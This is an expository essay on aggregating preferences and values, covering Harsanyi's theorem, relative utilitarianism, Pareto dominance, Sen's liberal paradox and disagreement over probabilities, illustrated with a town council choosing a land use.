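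Even when both comparisons are possible, we still have to choose a rule. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that a few more conditions leave only two, apart from differences in how ties are handled. The rule must treat everyone alike, ignore people who are indifferent between all the options, and not always side with someone who will be best off whichever option is chosen. The two remaining rules are the utilitarian one and a version of the max-min rule that looks at the next worst-off person when the worst off are tied.

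Harsanyi thought that we make such comparisons by estimating how another person would feel from their circumstances and psychology. We know little about the psychological laws involved, so we make mistakes, especially about people whose background is very different from ours, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding how much other people really enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If this increase is the common unit, someone who notices finer differences may count for more, so the unit has to be morally justified as well as measured.

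### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, tried to derive the utilitarian sum instead of assuming it. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory.
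- So does the group's.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high, and it ranks it higher if the lottery is also better for someone.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every option x,

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

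This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem. Harsanyi's theorem is about one fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't use the independence condition, which matters only when preferences change.

A proof by Peitler and Schlag looks for lotteries that everyone finds equally good. Suppose the building could also become a youth club, which Paula rates at 6 and Quinn at 2. A coin toss between the gym and the library has an average of 5 for each of them, and so does a coin toss between the café and the youth club. Paula and Quinn are both indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be too. Since the group also follows expected utility theory,

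U(gym) + U(library) = U(café) + U(youth club).

The group's utilities for the first three options therefore determine its utility for the fourth. A weighted sum for two people has three adjustable numbers, the two weights and the constant, which is enough to match the group's utilities for the gym, the café and the library. It then also matches the youth club, because Paula's and Quinn's ratings satisfy the same equation. The same argument covers any further option. The weights must be positive because some pairs of lotteries differ only in how good they are for Paula, and the group has to prefer the one that is better for her. The same holds for Quinn.

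The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A council that counted Paula's units 100 times as heavily as Quinn's would meet all three assumptions and choose the gym. Describing the group's utility as an unweighted sum doesn't help, because the units are arbitrary. We can multiply Paula's ratings by 100 and then add them to Quinn's with equal weights. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this criticism.

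Harsanyi's second argument uses an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. An observer with a 50% chance of being Paula and a 50% chance of being Quinn would average their utilities. But the observer must first judge whether it is better to be Paula with a gym or Quinn with a library, so the argument relies on an interpersonal comparison. Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, believed that people in this position would follow the max-min rule.

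Critics have also questioned whether a group should follow expected utility theory. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally badly. Many people think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving the kidney to one of them. But if the two results are equally good, a group that follows expected utility theory must consider the toss exactly as good as giving the kidney to either patient without one. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967.

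### Do lottery utilities measure welfare?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of welfare. Quinn's rating of 8 for the café is based on which risks he would take to get the library, so it may reflect a dislike of gambling as well as how much he would enjoy the café. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is only ordinal, meaning that any other set of numbers that puts a person's lotteries in the same order represents their preferences equally well.

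Suppose Quinn's welfare is 0 with the gym, 5 with the café and 10 with the library. If Paula's welfare matches her lottery ratings, total welfare is 10 for the gym, 9 for the café and 10 for the library, so the café is now the worst option. No weights on the lottery ratings can put it last, because a unit of Paula's would have to count for more than 4/3 of a unit of Quinn's to put the café below the gym, and for less than 1/2 to put it below the library.

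Harsanyi's side can answer that a council maximizing expected total welfare would sometimes impose a gamble that both residents reject. A lottery with a 30% chance of the gym and a 70% chance of the library gives Paula an average of 3 and Quinn an average of 7 on their lottery scales. Both would rather have the café, at 4 and 8. But total welfare is 10 whether the lottery picks the gym or the library, and only 9 with the café, so the council would choose the lottery. To avoid this, a defender of Sen's distinction would have to find another way for the council to handle risk.

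In a published exchange with Harsanyi, Sen accepted that lottery utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but he did not think we had to use them whenever we discuss welfare. Harsanyi replied that someone who always chose policies by a weighted sum of these utilities, but refused to call them welfare, would be running an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a quantity is meaningful only if we can say how to measure it, while Sen was content to rely on introspection. She thinks both views are too extreme. She proposes that before the 1940s, words like "well-being" didn't refer to any particular numerical scale, and that Harsanyi then gave them one precise meaning. On this view, the dispute is about words. This is convincing if there was never a fact about whether the café is halfway up Quinn's welfare scale. If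 there is such a fact, the dispute also affects which option the council should choose.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi while giving Sen more of what he wanted. They start from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes, defined without lotteries, and assume it can be extended to lotteries and still meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. They prove that anyone who meets those conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the original utilitarian sum. The assumption fails for a ranking that puts the café last, since no weights on the lottery utilities would produce that ranking.

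*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares lottery utility with the mathematician Franz Alt's measure, which is based on comparing changes instead of gambles. Each measure has its own utilitarian theorem. If the assumptions of both theorems hold, the two measures must coincide for every person, so Quinn couldn't rate the café at 8 on one and 5 on the other. The paper concludes that one of Harsanyi's assumptions is much stronger than it looks, rather than taking the result as evidence that lottery utility is the right measure.

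### Rescaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1

A common way to set the weights is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then add them up. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. The council rescaled its scores for wildlife and recreation in the same way. For the gym, the café and the library, this means dividing every rating by 10, and the café wins by 1.2 to 1.

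The result again depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a slaughterhouse. Paula rates it 0, the same as the library, but Quinn, who would live next door to it, rates it −90.

| Option | Paula | Quinn | Paula rescaled | Quinn rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Café | 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| Library | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slaughterhouse | 0 | −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

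The gym now wins because of the slaughterhouse, an option that every other option dominates and nobody would choose. The difference between the gym and the library used to cover Quinn's whole scale and now covers a tenth of it. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated options can change its result.

Only Quinn's other preferences shrink, because the list includes a dreadful option for him, the slaughterhouse, and none for Paula. One could reply that the shrinking is accurate, since his preferences among the other three options are mild compared with what he can feel. The group in Pearce's example did need this kind of information, but there each of the four healthy children had a dreadful option too, an imagined outcome in which that child died.

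The rule also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. Paula might walk past the building once a year, while Quinn sees it every day. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that such comparisons are morally unattractive even if we can make them. Someone happy with cheap food would count as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, as long as each gets their favourite.

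Peitler and Schlag, who defend rescaling, show how it can change a policy decision. In their example, a seller with no production costs can charge students and adults different prices, or the law can require one price for everyone. Consumer surplus is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did pay.

| Prices | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total | Students rescaled | Adults rescaled |
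|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for students, $35 for adults | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $30 for everyone | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Counting surplus in dollars favours the single price. Rescaling instead measures each person's surplus as a share of what they would get if the product were free. If there are as many students as adults, rescaling favours separate prices, because a single price lowers the students' rescaled surplus by 0.19 and raises the adults' by only 0.08. If students are less than about 29% of buyers, rescaling also favours the single price.

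### Axioms that single out the weights

Peitler and Schlag derive two rescaling rules from conditions on how a group should rank options. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions, require the group to treat everyone alike, and relax one of two demands that Arrow made. The first demand is that people's preferences about options that aren't on the list must not affect the ranking. The second is that removing an option must not change how the group ranks the rest.

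To relax these demands, they call an option comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some lottery over those others is exactly as good as that option. The slaughterhouse isn't comparable to the other three uses, because no lottery over them is as bad for Quinn. If they limit the second demand to comparable options and keep the first in full, the group must rescale utilities over the options on the list. If they instead relax the first in a similar way and keep the second in full, the group must rescale utilities over every option that could ever be on the list. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

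The argument for equal weights uses options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. The gym is best for Paula and worst for Quinn, and the library is best for Quinn and worst for Paula. A group that treats the two of them alike has no reason to prefer either option, so Paula's full scale, from worst to best, must count as much as Quinn's.

Under the second rule, adding the slaughterhouse to the list changes nothing, because the rule already covers every possible option. But the council has to decide what is possible. If it counts the slaughterhouse as possible, the gym wins, and if it doesn't, the café can win.

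Gonczarowski and Segev rescale each person's utility over only the Pareto front, including undominated lotteries. They then look for a measure of how far each option falls short of the best one. The measure must respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike, value a lottery at its average and satisfy a version of independence. It must also stay the same if the whole society is duplicated, and give at least one option a shortfall of zero. They prove that only one measure meets all six conditions, apart from the choice of unit. It is the average loss of rescaled utility per person, which is 0 for the café and 0.1 for the gym.

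This measure ignores dominated options, so the slaughterhouse has no effect and the café still wins. But if someone proposes a casino, which Paula rates at 11 and Quinn at −90, the result changes. The casino is undominated because it is Paula's favourite, so it stretches Quinn's scale, and the gym beats the café by about 1.81 to 1.34. An option that only one person would choose can therefore still change the winner.

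The dispute has therefore largely moved from weights to axioms. That is some progress, because a council can discuss whether a dominated proposal should affect its decision before anyone knows who would benefit. A bare claim that Paula should count twice as much as Quinn would be much harder to discuss. But the axioms contain no evidence about how much either of them cares. If the council learned that Paula hardly ever visits the street, all three rules would still give her the same range as Quinn.

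Caradonna and Raines (2026) explain in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* why some choice of this kind is unavoidable. They call people's utilities comparable when those utilities share a unit. A shared unit requires a change that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, wherever they start, and that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences. One extra recreation point could be that change for Ana and Cleo if we scale both their utilities so that it adds 1. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, must add up utilities.

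However, one extra wildlife point would work equally well as the unit, and switching between these two units changed the winner for the councillor who was unsure between Ana's view and Cleo's. For preferences over lotteries, Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, differ only in the unit they use. They conclude that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations.

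### Relaxing Harsanyi's assumptions

Harsanyi assumed that everyone can rank every pair of lotteries. Dora could not rank some pairs because she accepted any weight on wildlife from 0.2 to 0.8. Earlier work had extended the theorem to people like her, who each have a set of utility functions. If the group respects unanimous rankings, each of its utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each person. But this condition still allows the group to ignore most of Dora's range of weights.

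Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a condition that covers people who withhold judgement. If nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group must not do so either. They assume that everyone's utility functions rank some pair of outcomes in the same order. The condition then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each person, some weighted sum of those functions is among the group's own functions. Some of the weights can be zero, so if the group were just Dora and Ben (who has a single weight of 0.55), the council could adopt Ben's ranking, ignore Dora's, and still meet both conditions.

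A group might also respect unanimity only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) considers this case. If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the group may still rate it lower, but by no more than ε on its own utility scale. The group's utility then stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. For example, if ε is 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the group's utility is within 2 points of that sum for every option. The result still assumes that the individuals and the group follow expected utility theory exactly, and it does not determine the weights.

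Harsanyi's theorem also has consequences for AI agents that combine objectives with different time preferences. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of an agent that plans each day to play now and work from tomorrow, and so never works. Pitis proves that an agent can't, in general, avoid such inconsistency unless its rewards depend on what it has already done.

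Another approach gives up expected utility theory. The axioms in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* are weaker than Harsanyi's. They still imply that comparisons of individual welfare determine the group's ranking, but they don't supply those comparisons.

In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) combine people's choices instead of their utilities, so they don't have to compare how strongly different people care. They treat choices as partly random, and require the group to choose one option more often than another whenever every member does. This supports judging a price change by its median effect across households, where the effect on each household is the most it could pay after the change without ending up worse off than before. Suppose two households gain 10 euros each and a third loses 50. The average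 effect is a loss of 10 euros, but the median is a gain of 10, so the change goes ahead. It would still go ahead if the third household lost 5,000 euros, as it would under a majority vote.

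## Is an option that does better on every value, or for every person, always better?

Almost every method so far relies on the assumption that an option is better overall if it is better on every value or for every person. The council used this assumption when it dropped the golf course, and the theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi both assume a version of it. Critics have challenged it with examples about values, rights and mistaken beliefs.

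### Can an improvement make something worse?

Chang imagines two lives that differ only in how pleasant they are, and thinks the more pleasant one may be worse because so much pleasure leaves it unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz give the less pleasant life 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and the more pleasant life 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. The more pleasant life dominates the other, so if it is worse overall, the principle is false.

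Hedden and Muñoz reply that anyone who thinks imbalance makes a life worse should count balance as a value. If we measure balance as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning, the lives score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100) on pleasure, meaning and balance. The more pleasant life is now worse in one respect, so it no longer dominates the other.

One objection is that balance can't be a value, because if it were, cutting the second life's pleasure from 100 to 50 would make that life better in one respect. It seems absurd that merely taking pleasure away could make a life better in any way. But Chang can't use this objection, since on Chang's view the same cut makes the life better overall. Someone who accepts the objection has little reason left to call the more pleasant life worse.

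Balance could also matter without being a separate value. Suppose we add the square roots of the scores, so that each extra point of pleasure or meaning counts for less than the one before. A life at (49, 49) then gets 7 + 7 = 14, while a life at (100, 0) gets only 10, even though its scores add up to 100 rather than 98. This rule favours balanced lives, but it still counts any increase in pleasure as an improvement if nothing else changes.

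Chang also argues that a philosopher can have too much of a certain kind of talent. Hedden and Muñoz compare this with courage. If courage means willingness to take risks, more of it makes a coward better and a reckless person worse. Being close to the right amount makes someone good, and nobody can be too close to it. They add that if "too much" were possible for every value, a philosopher could be better than another in talent, originality, clarity and everything else that matters, and still be the worse philosopher.

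Other critics think an improvement can be too small to matter. Cristian Constantinescu imagines adding two mildly insightful lines to a David Lodge novel, which makes it slightly more insightful but perhaps no better. Nien-hê Hsieh makes a similar point about two essays that both deserve a B, although one is better than the other in every relevant respect. Hedden and Muñoz answer that any change large enough to make the novel more insightful is large enough to make it better, if only barely. Calling the two versions equally good creates a further problem. If each of a thousand such changes left the novel exactly as good as before, the final version would be exactly as good as the original, however much more insightful it had become.

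These replies all depend on what counts as a value. Hedden and Muñoz define a value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall goodness responds. With that definition, the dominance principle is very hard to refute, because any counterexample becomes a reason to revise the list of values. But a table of scores isn't enough to tell whether its columns are values in this sense. For example, if residents want some recreation on the site but dislike crowds, a recreation score that counts visitors isn't a value in this sense.

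### Fronts drawn in the wrong quantities

Engineers face this problem whenever they draw a front in quantities they can measure, such as cost, duration or emissions. Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, points out that such quantities don't show what anyone prefers. On the same project, an operations manager may want a longer duration to allow for delays, while a commercial manager wants a shorter one to earn revenue sooner. Someone else may want something in between.

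Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, tested what happens if a designer removes the dominated designs before asking about preferences. They constructed six problems, each with two measured quantities and one or two people. To be fair to the method, they drew a front for every combination of directions (less of both quantities, more of both, and less of either one with more of the other) and kept every design on any of the four fronts. In three of the six problems, the design with the highest total preference was not on any front.

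Suppose the town can lay its footpaths over any duration from 6 to 18 months, at any cost from 1 to 3 million euros, in any combination. Residents want the lowest cost and a duration of 12 months. If the council assumes that lower cost and shorter duration are better, the 6-month plan at 1 million dominates all the others. If it assumes that lower cost and longer duration are better, the 18-month plan at 1 million does. If it assumes that higher cost is better, the dominant plan costs 3 million and again takes either 6 or 18 months. The plan residents want, 12 months for 1 million, is not on the Pareto front under any of these assumptions.

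When the two quantities limited each other, so that the possible designs formed a disc, the four fronts together covered its whole edge. The method then found the preferred design if people wanted a middle amount of only one quantity, but missed it if they wanted a middle amount of both.

The preferred design can also disappear when nobody wants a middle amount of something. For example, a player might want the largest possible sports field, though each extra hectare matters less to them than the one before, while a birdwatcher wants the smallest possible field and minds each extra hectare more than the one before.

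| Size of field (hectares) | Player | Birdwatcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | −25 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

A Pareto front drawn in hectares keeps only the largest field if more is better, and only the smallest if less is better. Either way it loses the 5-hectare field, which has the highest total. Özer and Wolfert found the same effect in a pair of problems where two people wanted to move one quantity in opposite directions but wanted the same middle amount of the other. The method found the best design when the opposed preferences were straight lines, but missed it when they were curved like those of the player and the birdwatcher.

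Özer and Wolfert conclude that designers should combine people's preferences first and not remove dominated designs beforehand. Their examples support only the narrower conclusion that designers should not remove designs for being dominated on measures such as hectares or duration. If we compare the three fields on the player's and the birdwatcher's ratings instead of hectares, none dominates another, so none is removed. Removing options that are dominated on ratings is safe in general, because a weighted sum of the ratings with positive weights never selects a dominated option. For the footpaths, replacing duration with closeness to 12 months is enough. Combining preferences first also requires the council to choose weights, which it can put off if it only removes options that are dominated on people's ratings.

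### The liberal paradox

Even if we know exactly what everyone wants, choosing what everyone prefers can conflict with people's rights. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed this with two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks the book is indecent and would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

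| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose a planner has to rank the three options and thinks that people should decide for themselves what they read.

- If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. Lewd reading it therefore ranks above nobody reading it.
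- If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. Nobody reading it therefore ranks above Prude reading it.
- Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it.

This is a cycle, so whatever the planner picks, another option ranks above it. Sen proved more generally that a rule can't always satisfy the Pareto principle if it must handle every possible set of rankings and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. These rights can be as trivial as deciding which side to sleep on, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Leaving some pairs unranked offered a way around Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't help here because the cycle leaves no maximal option.

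A planner who starts by removing dominated options will remove the one in which Lewd reads the book, which is the only option that respects both people's rights. Each of the two remaining options denies someone a right. Either Prude has to read the book despite preferring not to, or Lewd can't read it despite wanting to.

One reply is to ignore preferences about other people's private affairs. Prude prefers reading the book to letting Lewd read it only because Prude wants to control what Lewd reads, and Lewd's preference is just as meddlesome. Julian Blau proved that the paradox can't arise without such preferences. If the planner ignores them, the Pareto principle no longer ranks Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it. The best outcome is then that Lewd reads it, followed by nobody reading it, and then by Prude reading it. But this solution overrides something that both people want,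 so it limits the Pareto principle. Sen hoped instead that people would come to respect one another's personal choices.

That hope may not be enough for some accounts of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this view faces a version of the same paradox, and that assuming well-behaved preferences does not easily resolve it. This makes sense, since people aren't free in Pettit's sense if they are safe only because their neighbours happen not to want to interfere.

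Many of Sen's critics argue that a right is a freedom to act, not, as he describes it, a say in how a planner ranks whole outcomes. On their account, Prude may refuse the book and Lewd may read it, and the planner may not force either of them, whatever the ranking. If both do as they like, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

They could also agree to the outcome they both prefer. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and neither would lose a right against their will. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it, so somebody would have to check that Prude kept the promise. If Prude chooses first, they may not need an agreement, because Prude knows that Lewd will read the book if Prude doesn't.

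This reply explains why no planner may force the book on Prude, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because two people who exercise their rights can still end up with an outcome that both rank below another. Gibbard gave an example with no planner, involving two neighbours who hate each other. One wants to paint her house blue rather than red, and the other wants to paint his green rather than yellow. Each would accept the colour they dislike if the other had to do the same. But each is better off using the colour they like whatever the other does, so the houses end up blue and green, even though both neighbours would have preferred red and yellow.

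### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

Unanimous preferences can also rest on a mistake. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who plan to duel but can each still back down. Each rates winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing and dying at −5. Each believes he has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel. Both therefore prefer to fight, and by the Pareto principle the duel is better than no duel.

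But their beliefs can't both be right, since their chances of winning must add up to 100%. The duel is worth fighting only for a man whose chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%, and that can't be true of both. Their two results add up to −4 whoever wins, so whatever probabilities they agreed on, the duel would have a negative expected value for at least one of them. This would still be true if losing were rated at only −2, because each man would then need a chance above 2/3.

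Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Mongin argues that preferences alone don't give an outside observer a reason to favour anything. For example, smokers may prefer to go on smoking even if stopping would be better for them. An observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, and if those reasons conflict, their agreement gives the observer no special reason to favour the option. This can happen even when everyone is rational, since each duellist may have drawn sensible conclusions from his own experience.

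The example shows that "better for everyone" is ambiguous, because a utility can measure either how good an option is for a person or how good that person judges it to be. Both men judge the duel to be better than no duel, but it can't turn out better for both of them.

Mongin is less convincing when he claims that spurious unanimity can occur even if everyone knows exactly what each option will lead to. Suppose Ana prefers the reserve with footpaths to the golf course because of the birds, and Cleo prefers it because of the walks. Their reasons differ, but both can get what they want, and neither has to be wrong about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the Pareto principle as more plausible when there is no uncertainty.

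### Why a group can't respect everyone's beliefs and values

Harsanyi's theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that it fails when people disagree about probabilities as well as values, because a group that follows expected utility theory and always respects unanimous preferences then has to ignore someone. Mongin later proved this in a more general setting.

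Suppose Ana thinks bitterns have a 70% chance of nesting in the reserve, and Ben thinks they have a 30% chance. The council has its own probability, q, and its utility is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities.

Consider a scheme that affects only Ana. She gains 1 if the birds nest and loses 2 if they don't. Her expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so she wants it, and Ben doesn't mind. The council must therefore rank it at least as high as doing nothing. If the council gives Ana any weight, its probability q that the birds nest must satisfy q − 2(1 − q) ≥ 0, so q must be at least 2/3.

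Another scheme affects only Ben, who gains 1 if the birds don't nest and loses 2 if they do. He also expects to gain 0.1, and Ana doesn't mind. If the council gives Ben any weight, q must be at most 1/3. No probability meets both conditions, so the council must give one of them zero weight. With other stakes, we can show that the council must assign exactly the same probability as everyone it gives any weight to. The argument works for any difference in beliefs, provided that each person cares about something that doesn't affect the others.

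The problem may come from Ana and Ben holding exact beliefs. They could instead each have a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the council can then respect both people only if their ranges overlap. If Ana's range is 50% to 80% and Ben's is 40% to 60%, the council can use any range between 50% and 60%.

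In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) extends this result to people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each probability p has a penalty c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible ones and larger for the rest. A person ranks option f at least as high as option g if, for every p, the expected utility of f plus c(p) is at least the expected utility of g. A less plausible p therefore prevents this ranking only if g's expected utility exceeds f's by a larger amount.

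Even so, Nakamura proves that the council must ignore someone unless everyone considers some probability among the most plausible. If Ana's single most plausible figure is 60% and Ben's is 59%, the council can't give weight to both, even if each finds the other's figure nearly as plausible. This is because the council's penalty for any probability must be at least each person's penalty times their weight. The council must give its most plausible probability a penalty of 0, so everyone with a positive weight must also give that probability a penalty of 0.

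This problem is small when Ana's and Ben's exact beliefs are close. If those beliefs are 59% and 60%, a council that uses a figure in between would overrule a unanimous preference only when a scheme's odds are very finely balanced. The council has to ignore Ana or Ben only if it insists on never overruling a preference they share.

### Narrower versions of the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues keep the principle only for options whose outcomes have probabilities everyone accepts. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group following expected utility theory meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities. Without further conditions, some weights could be zero or negative. If the two duellists count equally, the group gives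 each a 50% chance of winning and rates the duel at −4, so it prefers no duel.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people can agree on a probability and still have information they ought to share. Suppose Ana knows whether the north pond is polluted, Ben knows whether the south pond is, and a scheme works only if exactly one of them is. If each thinks the other pond has a 50% chance of being polluted, both give the scheme a 50% chance of working. The restricted principle then applies because they agree on the probability, and the council must approve the scheme if both like those odds. Yet if Ana and Ben shared what they know, they would be certain whether the scheme would work.

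Other economists apply the principle only when the chances are nearly objective, as with a coin toss. This still makes the group's utility a weighted sum, but it lets the group settle its beliefs separately. That is sensible, because the group needs evidence to decide how likely the birds are to nest, but a moral judgement to decide how much Ana's interests count.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that allows people to disagree about probabilities. An option passes the test against another if everyone it affects prefers it, and if they would all still prefer it under at least one shared belief about those probabilities. They compare three exchanges.

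| Exchange | Do both sides want it? | Could both want it with the same belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple | Yes | Yes, since they differ only in taste |
| Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on the price of oil | Yes | No |
| Barry pays for Agnes's start-up in return for half the profit | Yes | Yes |

Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a 1/3 chance. They each bet a dollar on it and the winner takes both, so each expects to finish with about $1.33. If they agreed on the probability, their expected amounts would add up to $2, so they couldn't both expect to gain. The fruit swap can have the same equations, with tastes in place of probabilities. But Alice can't be wrong about preferring apples, whereas at least one of Ann and Bill must be wrong about the probability.

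Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but she isn't willing to risk $1 million of her own. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%. He is offered a deal in which he gains $5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so he still expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. Both would want the deal even if they agreed on 30%, so their disagreement isn't what makes them trade.

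Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too strict for people who have no exact probabilities. It is also lenient in one way, because the shared belief can be one that nobody holds or has any reason to hold. An agreement that passes the test may therefore still depend on a mistake, even though it doesn't depend on a contradiction.

### Weights that change from option to option

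Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a case in which two moral theories prefer the same option, but the combined ranking favors the other. A firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin or one unconscious patient. One theory judges each act by its consequences. The other follows rules, such as saving people in danger, and considers consequences only when no rule applies. Both theories give saving the insulin the higher score.

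| | Insulin | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences only | 1 | 0 |
| Rules first | 4 | 3 |
| Confidence in each theory, after adjustment | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Combined score | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot starts with a confidence of 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second. It has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable, and it multiplies its confidence in a theory by 0.1 when that theory's score depends on a prediction. Both theories' scores for the insulin do, so the confidences are unchanged once they are rescaled to add up to 1. For the patient, only the first theory's score depends on a prediction, so confidence in the second theory rises to about 0.87 after rescaling, and the patient gets a higher overall score than the insulin.

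Szabo and Modgil don't think this is a problem. They compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which women can have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, because more of them apply to the departments that are hardest to get into.

But the patient's win depends on where we put zero on the first theory's scale, which is arbitrary. If we add 3 to both of that theory's scores, the insulin still scores 1 point higher on it, but the combined scores become 4 for the insulin and 3 for the patient, so the insulin wins. Adding a constant can change the winner when the options have different weights, but not when they share the same weights. If the prediction about the insulin is unreliable, it would be better to lower the insulin's scores, which could change the theories' rankings and remove the conflict with the Pareto principle.

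Hedden and Muñoz discuss a similar difficulty in science, where simplicity might count for more in physics than in ecology. A physics theory could then rank above an ecological theory that is simpler and fits its data better. They suggest looking for deeper values that explain why simplicity matters more in one field, before giving up the idea that the scores on each value determine which option is better.

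### When dominance is still a safe guide

The council can still drop the golf course, because none of the objections applies here. Ana, Ben and Cleo accept all the scores in the table, want more of both wildlife and recreation at every level, and are choosing a use for public land rather than telling anyone what to read.

The case would be different if the residents agreed only because they expected different results. Suppose Ana supported the reserve with footpaths because she thought it would keep visitors away, and Cleo because she thought it would attract them. The council should then find out how many visitors to expect before counting their agreement in the plan's favour. It should also keep the scores of any plan it drops, in case the table left out a value.

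In private matters, two people can use dominance to see that they would both gain from a deal, but dominance doesn't entitle anyone else to impose it. For example, the council has no right to order Prude to read the book, even though Prude and Lewd are free to agree to it themselves.

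## How can people choose one option from the undominated set?

Dropping the golf course leaves the town with four plans, and Ana and Cleo still want different ones. They could bargain, but the result would depend partly on the fallback point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose a developer will build the golf course unless Ana and Cleo settle on something else. Ana gives the golf course a total of 5 and the sports fields only 3.6, so she would refuse the sports fields. Cleo would refuse the closed reserve for the same reason, so each would block the other's favourite even though neither wants the golf course.

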